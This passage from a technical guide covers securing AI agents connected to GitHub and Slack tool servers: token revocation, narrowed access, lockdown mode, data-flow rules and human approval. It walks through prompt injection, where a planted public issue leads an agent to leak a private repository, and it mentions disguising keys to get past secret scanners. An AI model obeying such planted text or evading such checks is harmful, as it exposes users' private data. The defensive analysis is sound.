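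The researchers tried four attacks, including token theft and an attempt to gain extra rights. All four succeeded on an ordinary setup and failed with the broker. This is encouraging, but four attacks are a small sample, and the broker's own designers built the test. An agent under an attacker's control can still do anything its pass allows. GitHub and Slack don't accept these passes, so the broker would still have to hold ordinary tokens for both services.

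### What to do after a leak

If a developer finds a GitHub token in a configuration file she committed to a repository last week, the order of her next steps matters because the token works until someone revokes it.

1. **Revoke the token at the platform.** GitHub's *Respond to a security incident* advises teams to treat a suspected leak as real if they can't quickly rule it out. The developer can delete the token in her account settings. On Slack, an app can revoke its own token with a call named `auth.revoke`. If the app uses rotation, this ends one token and leaves the app installed. Otherwise, someone usually has to install the app again. If a thief may also have the refresh token and client secret, uninstalling the app revokes all the tokens for that installation. The developer should then replace the client secret too.

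2. **Issue a replacement.** The new token should go into a keychain or vault, not back into the file that leaked. Truffle Security found that 5.9% of the repositories it studied had reintroduced a secret after a developer removed one. GitHub's guide leaves replacement until after a full investigation. That is safer if an intruder may still be on the computer that will receive the new token.

3. **Read the access logs.** The search should start from the day the token leaked, not the day someone noticed. GitHub's audit log can show new tokens, changed permissions and private repositories that someone has made public. An attacker may also have left another way in, such as a webhook, an app or a deploy key, which gives access to a single repository. If the token could read a repository that contained other secrets, the team should replace those as well.

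4. **Clean the files and the history.** GitHub recommends saving logs and copies of affected files first, since the cleanup can destroy evidence.

Software can revoke a leaked token without waiting for a person. In a demonstration by Truffle Security, an automated job detected a GitHub token and revoked it 12 seconds after someone pushed it to a repository. Such a job is most useful in private repositories, because GitHub already revokes tokens it finds in public ones. The job may occasionally interrupt a working service, but that risk is worth accepting.

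### Why deleting the file is not enough

A token deleted from a file stays in the repository's history. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, even if the team rewrites that history, the old version may survive in forks, in pull requests and on other people's computers. GitHub may also keep a cached page that anyone with the commit's identifier can open. The team needs an administrator's help to remove the cached pages and the references in pull requests.

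Rewriting the repository's history can make the problem worse. If a colleague with an old copy downloads the new version and then uploads their work, they can put the token back. Anyone who kept an old copy can also compare it with the new one and see exactly what the team removed. GitHub notes that once the team has revoked the token, rewriting the history may not be worth the trouble.

Many developers replace a leaked secret in the file without revoking it. Truffle Security searched GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025 and found about 22,000 working secrets. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. In 33% of cases, the developer had replaced the secret in the file but not revoked it. Another 2.3% had deleted the repository or made it private, 0.9% had rewritten its history, and the remaining 63.7% had done nothing. These shares probably describe only the secrets that still worked, because they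 add up to almost 100% without counting anyone who revoked a secret.

### Why organisations delay

GitGuardian keeps retesting secrets that leaked in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026, so only about one in twelve of the working secrets stopped working during that year. Among secrets leaked in 2025, 77% still worked, so many owners who revoke leaked secrets at all seem to do so early.

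These figures cover all kinds of secrets, and the 2022 set predates MCP. They probably overstate how long publicly exposed GitHub and Slack tokens stay valid, since both companies revoke the ones they find. Some of the secrets may also belong to abandoned projects with nothing worth stealing.

According to GitGuardian's *Why exposed secrets stay valid*, owners either don't know about the leak or lack the resources, procedures or urgency to respond. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Truffle Security reported the secrets it found to their users and to partner companies, and four in five of the secrets still worked six months later. Some of the warnings may have gone unread, however.

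Teams also leave leaked credentials active because they fear breaking something. GitGuardian notes that teams copy the same credential into build systems, container images and several repositories, and share it with vendors. If nobody has a list of the copies, revoking the credential could stop a product from working. In some companies, the developer who leaked the token also doesn't have permission to revoke it.

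GitHub lets the owners of some large enterprise accounts cut off or delete all their users' credentials in an emergency, but warns that recovery could take months. Revoking a single token is much less disruptive, especially if only one tool server uses it.

Teams can make that decision easier before anything leaks. Kenney and colleagues recommend recording each connection's owner, permissions, expiry date and replacement procedure. A team can then practise replacing a token that hasn't leaked by creating a new one, switching the tool server to it and revoking the old one. If something unexpected stops working, it was using a forgotten copy of the old token. After a real leak, the team has to revoke the old token first, even if the tool server is unavailable until the new one is in place.

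## Limiting what an agent can do with a valid token

A credential broker hides a token from the agent but still adds it to every request the agent is allowed to make, including harmful ones. Operators therefore need to limit the requests too. They can give the agent less access, restrict where it sends the data it has read, or ask a person to approve its actions.

### Narrower access

Limits that GitHub or Slack enforces are the hardest to get around, because they apply to every call that uses the token. On GitHub, the operator can create a fine-grained token for selected repositories and give it read-only access unless the task needs more. On Slack, the operator can use a bot token, invite the bot to only a few channels, and leave out the `chat:write` scope if the agent never has to post.

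GitHub's README recommends separate tokens for separate projects. For example, a developer might have one token that can write only to a public game's repository and another that can only read her private repositories. She also needs to use them in separate sessions, because an agent with both could read private code with one token and publish it with the other.

GitHub's tool server has settings of its own. By default it offers tools for repositories, issues, pull requests, users and some general context. The groups for repositories and pull requests alone contained 27 tools when GitHub (2025) let operators choose tools one by one. An agent that only summarizes issues could use these settings:

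```
--read-only --tools list_issues,issue_read
```

Read-only mode takes priority over the tool list, so if the operator adds a tool that can change data by mistake, the server leaves it out. A short list also makes the agent cheaper to run. GitHub found that loading 3 to 10 common tools instead of the default groups used roughly 60–90% less of the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once.

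These settings restrict the agent but not the token. If the server uses a classic token with the `repo` scope, a thief who copies the token can still change code. An agent that can run shell commands might also find the token and call GitHub's API directly. A short tool list also doesn't limit which repositories the agent can reach, since `list_issues` works on any repository the token covers.

Read-only mode would have stopped the Pacman leak, but not if the same agent could also post to Slack or send web requests.

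### Lockdown mode

In December 2025 GitHub added lockdown mode, the kind of filter that DevClass had called crude. In this mode, the server checks whether the author of an issue, pull request or comment in a public repository can push code there. If the author can't, the server returns an error instead of the issue or pull request, and leaves the author's comments and reviews out of its results. Lockdown mode doesn't affect private repositories.

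GitHub's list of affected tools doesn't include `list_issues` or the tool that reads files. Text written by outsiders may still reach the agent through them, so an operator should test the mode with an issue from an outside account before relying on it.

Lockdown mode can also block too much. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test on a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server refused both an outsider's issue and one whose author was probably a maintainer, because the tester's token had no permission to look up either author's rights. The mode therefore seems to suit people who maintain a project, not people who want to read someone else's. The test also doesn't show that the server can tell maintainers from outsiders, because both lookups failed.

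Whether or not lockdown mode is on, the server removes invisible characters and some other hidden text from issues and pull requests. This should stop some of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, but not attacks written in visible text, like the Pacman issue.

### One repository per session

A token's permissions apply to each call separately, so an agent allowed to read private files and post publicly can read a private file and then post its contents. A data-flow rule takes earlier calls into account, so it can block the post after the agent has read the file.

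Invariant Labs published such a rule with its account of the Pacman leak: an agent may use only one repository per session. Before each call to a repository tool, a program compares the call's `owner` and `repo` values with those of earlier calls and refuses the call if either differs. Suppose a developer called Ana owns a public repository, `pacman`, and a private one, `finances`. A planted issue leads her agent to attempt three calls:

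1. The agent calls `list_issues` for `ana/pacman`. There is no earlier call to compare, so the program allows it, and the planted text enters the conversation.
2. The agent calls `get_file_contents` for `ana/finances`. The owner is the same but the repository is different, so the program refuses.
3. The agent calls `create_pull_request` for `ana/pacman`. Both values match the first call, so the program allows it if the session continues. The pull request contains nothing from `finances`, because the agent never received the file.

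The rule also stops useful work. Ana might ask the agent to read a bug report in `pacman` and check whether her private sequel has the same bug. The task would fail because the agent would have to read a second repository. Comparing two public repositories would fail too, even though it involves no private data.

Limiting an agent to one repository doesn't stop leaks within that repository. A public repository can hold private material, such as a draft security advisory describing an unfixed flaw. GitHub's server has a tool for reading a repository's advisories. An attacker could plant an issue with instructions for the agent to read the draft and paste it into a public comment, using only calls that name the same repository.

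Some calls also have no single repository to compare. The server's code search can cover many repositories, and gists (GitHub's shareable text snippets) don't belong to a repository. An operator who adopts the rule has to turn off these tools or write further rules for them.

### SAMOS

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), presents SAMOS, a more general system designed for any MCP server. SAMOS applies information-flow control, which labels data or programs and uses those labels to decide where information may go.

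The operator lists a gateway in the host application's configuration file instead of the tool servers, so every call to those servers passes through the gateway. The tool's developer or the operator gives each tool two labels, one for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to. Each label is either high (confidential) or low. Optional labels describe what else the tool needs, such as network access or certain files.

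A session normally starts low, and the gateway updates its level after each call. In Ana's case, reading the public issues marks the session as low. When the agent then tries to read `finances`, the gateway refuses the request because it is for high data and the session contains public content.

SAMOS therefore stops the leak at the same call as Invariant's rule, and it also prevents Ana from checking her private sequel after reading a public bug report. But it lets an agent compare two public repositories or two private ones, which is an improvement for developers who work mainly with one kind.

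A label on the tool isn't always enough, because `get_file_contents` reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool return a label with each result or splitting it into separate tools for public and private files. Both options require changes to the server, so an operator can't get full protection by putting SAMOS in front of GitHub's current server.

In a single case study, SAMOS blocks the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Ntousakis writes that it preserves the server's original functionality, but reports no tests of ordinary tasks and no error rates. SAMOS also assumes that the tools are honest, and people have to write all the labels by hand. Because there are only two levels, two clients' private repositories have the same label, so the labels alone would not stop an agent from copying code between them.

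### Labels in GitHub's own server

GitHub's server can now label each result as public or private and as trusted or untrusted, an optional feature that Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes. The server only supplies the labels, and the host application has to enforce a rule based on them. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has experimental support for this.

The rule is that an agent that has read both untrusted text and private data may not post in public. The agent can still read private code after a public issue, which makes this rule less restrictive than the other two:

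| Call | One repository per session | SAMOS | Labels with a limit on public posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in `ana/pacman` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a file in `ana/finances` | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Open a pull request in `ana/pacman` | Allowed, with no private data | Allowed, with no private data | Refused, or sent to Ana for review |

Ana's agent could now read the bug report and fix her private sequel without interruption. It could not reply to the person who reported the bug, even with "thanks, fixed", unless Ana approved the reply or started a new session.

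The labels also cover the draft advisory that the one-repository rule misses. The server labels unpublished advisories as private even in a public repository, according to the package documentation on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for the Go programming language. Microsoft describes issues in private repositories as trusted, but the package labels all issue text as untrusted. Labeling it untrusted is safer because people often paste outside text into private issues.

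Copilot CLI doesn't yet cover all of the GitHub server's tools, and it doesn't cover any other MCP servers. An agent that is also connected to a Slack server could still send private code out in a Slack message. Microsoft has released a gateway for adding labels to other servers, but someone has to write the labelling code and a policy for each tool.

Microsoft's sample policy for posting in Microsoft Teams looks up the channel's members and asks the user before the agent shares anything with people who could not already read it. This resembles the check that would have kept the layoffs out of the project channel, but the sample skips it if everything the agent has read counts as trusted. That exception makes sense in a defence against attackers. However, if the operator treats colleagues' messages as trusted, the policy would not stop an accidental leak based only on those messages.

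GitHub Agentic Workflows, the feature tested in GitLost, tracks which data is private but does not yet use this information to block anything. GitHub Next acknowledges that its filter therefore cannot prevent leaks between repositories. A team can instead use the `repos` field to limit the workflow to a single repository, which would have kept the GitLost agent from accessing the private one.

More detailed labels might reduce the number of interruptions. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a system for web-browsing agents in which operators label individual parts of a page. No attack succeeded against any of five models, and the system needed fewer human approvals than earlier defences with the same guarantees. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't transfer directly to Slack and GitHub tool servers, which would need their own labels.

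### Blocking recognized secrets

GitHub's remote server has blocked recognized secrets in tool calls to public repositories since August 2025. The protection now also covers private repositories that use GitHub Advanced Security, a paid product, according to GitHub's documentation. It applies even if push protection is off in the repository's settings.

The block works because many secrets have a fixed format, such as GitHub's `ghp_` prefix, so a scanner can find one in a comment without knowing whose it is or how the agent got it.

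Leaked prose and source code have no such format. "The release has slipped to March" could be an announcement or a company secret, and a function from a private repository looks like any other function. Whether the text is confidential depends on where it came from, and a scanner that checks only the outgoing message can't determine that. GitHub says that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks".

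An attacker may also be able to disguise a key by telling the agent to reverse it or put spaces between its characters. Secret blocking is still worth having because it catches accidents and simple attacks and barely inconveniences users. The main drawback is that it may stop an agent from posting a realistic fake key in documentation or a test.

### Slack's approval steps for outside servers

Slack has an approval process for MCP servers, but it applies only when Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, connects to services outside Slack. For example, Slackbot might fetch a design from Figma or check a ticket in Jira. Slack describes three steps:

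1. A developer lists the server's address in the settings of a Slack app and requests a scope called `mcp:connect`.
2. An administrator reviews the app and the domains it wants to contact. If the developer later adds a server on another domain, the administrator has to approve the app again.
3. Each user connects their own account, normally by logging in to the outside service.

Slackbot mainly proves whom it is acting for through OAuth with PKCE, which gives each user a separate token that administrators can revoke. A company's internal server can instead accept requests that Slack has signed and that identify the user, so users don't have to log in again. For internal use and testing, a developer can set a static header containing one token for the whole workspace.

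Slack says that every call runs as the authenticated user under all three methods. This is hard to reconcile with its description of static headers, which don't identify individual users. If an outside server receives only a shared token, it can't apply each person's permissions. Slack advises against static headers for production systems that handle sensitive data.

Slackbot connects only to remote servers, so it never starts a program on the user's computer. The first release offers only tools that read data, and Slack says that tools that write or delete data will require confirmation each time.

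None of this limits a code editor that reads Slack through a tool server. The editor's access depends on the token's type and scopes and, if the server needs a Slack app, on the administrator's approval of that app. So even if an administrator has reviewed every server that Slackbot can reach, employees' agents may still read private channels from outside Slack.

An approved MCP server can return text that a stranger wrote, and Slackbot then has to read it, so Slack also overstates its case when it says that MCP "isn't a new security surface". Slack says that it has safeguards against prompt injection but gives no success rates for them.

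### Human approval

Asking the user to approve each call can in principle stop any leak, including those that no rule anticipates. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

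If people catch each dangerous request 13.6% of the time and have two independent chances, as in the Pacman demonstration, they would stop about a quarter of such leaks (1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25). If they catch each request 5% of the time, they would stop about a tenth. Even a tenth may be too high, since a request to read one's own repository doesn't look dangerous. But the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the outcome, so real users might catch more.

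Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Most check requests to write or delete more closely, and 98% are more willing to allow reading. An attack that begins by reading a private file therefore starts with the kind of request people are least likely to question.

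By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Uninformative permission prompts contributed to 31, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval usually is.

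"Always allow" is especially risky for tools that work on many repositories. Ana might choose it for `get_file_contents` while working on her game. If the host stores the approval by tool name only, she has also approved reading the `finances` repository.

Clearer prompts seem to help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who approved every action separately blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, a much higher share than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. But the session was short, and the actions were everyday ones such as buying travel insurance.

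Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These participants blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" in 114 of 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked. Rules set in advance protect people only if they choose "never" for some actions.

Anthropic now uses a classifier, a model that reviews each call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and since August 2026 it has replaced manual approval as the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans. It also checks whether a push or pull request goes to a public or a private repository, which is relevant to leaks like the Pacman one. Anthropic benefits from a good result, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. An 11% miss rate is still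 high when an attacker can keep trying, so the classifier doesn't replace a token with narrow permissions.

Requiring a person's approval is most useful for the few calls that could cause a leak, such as a public post after the agent has read private data. The approval prompt should show where the data came from and who could read it. Ana would be much more likely to notice a leak if she saw "this pull request includes text from `finances`" than if she saw a request to run `create_pull_request`.

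### Comparing the controls

No single control covers every route, so operators have to combine several. For most developers, the best place to start is a token limited to selected repositories and a short list of allowed tools, because both are available now and neither depends on anyone noticing an attack.

| Control | Leaks it stops | Leaks it does not stop | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
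| Selected repositories or channels | Anything from places the token can't reach | Leaks from the places it can reach | The agent can't help with other projects |
| Separate tokens for public and private work | Private data published from a public session | Leaks when both tokens are in one session | The user has to switch sessions |
| Read-only access | Leaks through posts, comments and pull requests | Leaks through another tool server or web requests | The agent can't make changes |
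| Short tool list | Leaks that need a missing tool | Misuse of the remaining tools; a stolen token | Low; the user adds tools as needed |
| Lockdown mode | Attacks in outsiders' issues and comments | Attacks in files, and possibly in lists of issues | The agent misses outsiders' bug reports |
| One repository per session | Copying from one repository to another | Leaks within a repository; searches and gists without extra rules | High for work across projects |
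| SAMOS | Private reads after public content | Copying between private repositories; dishonest tools | Manual labels; no private work after public reading |
| Labels with a limit on public posts | Public posts after the agent reads untrusted and private material | Leaks through tools without labels | Some public replies need approval |
| Secret blocking | Keys and tokens in a known format | Prose, source code and disguised keys | Very low |
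| Slack's approval steps | Slackbot connections to unapproved servers | Outside agents reading Slack; planted text from approved servers | Administrators have to review each app |
| Human approval of each call | Any leak the user notices | Leaks the user approves out of habit or with "always allow" | High; constant interruptions |
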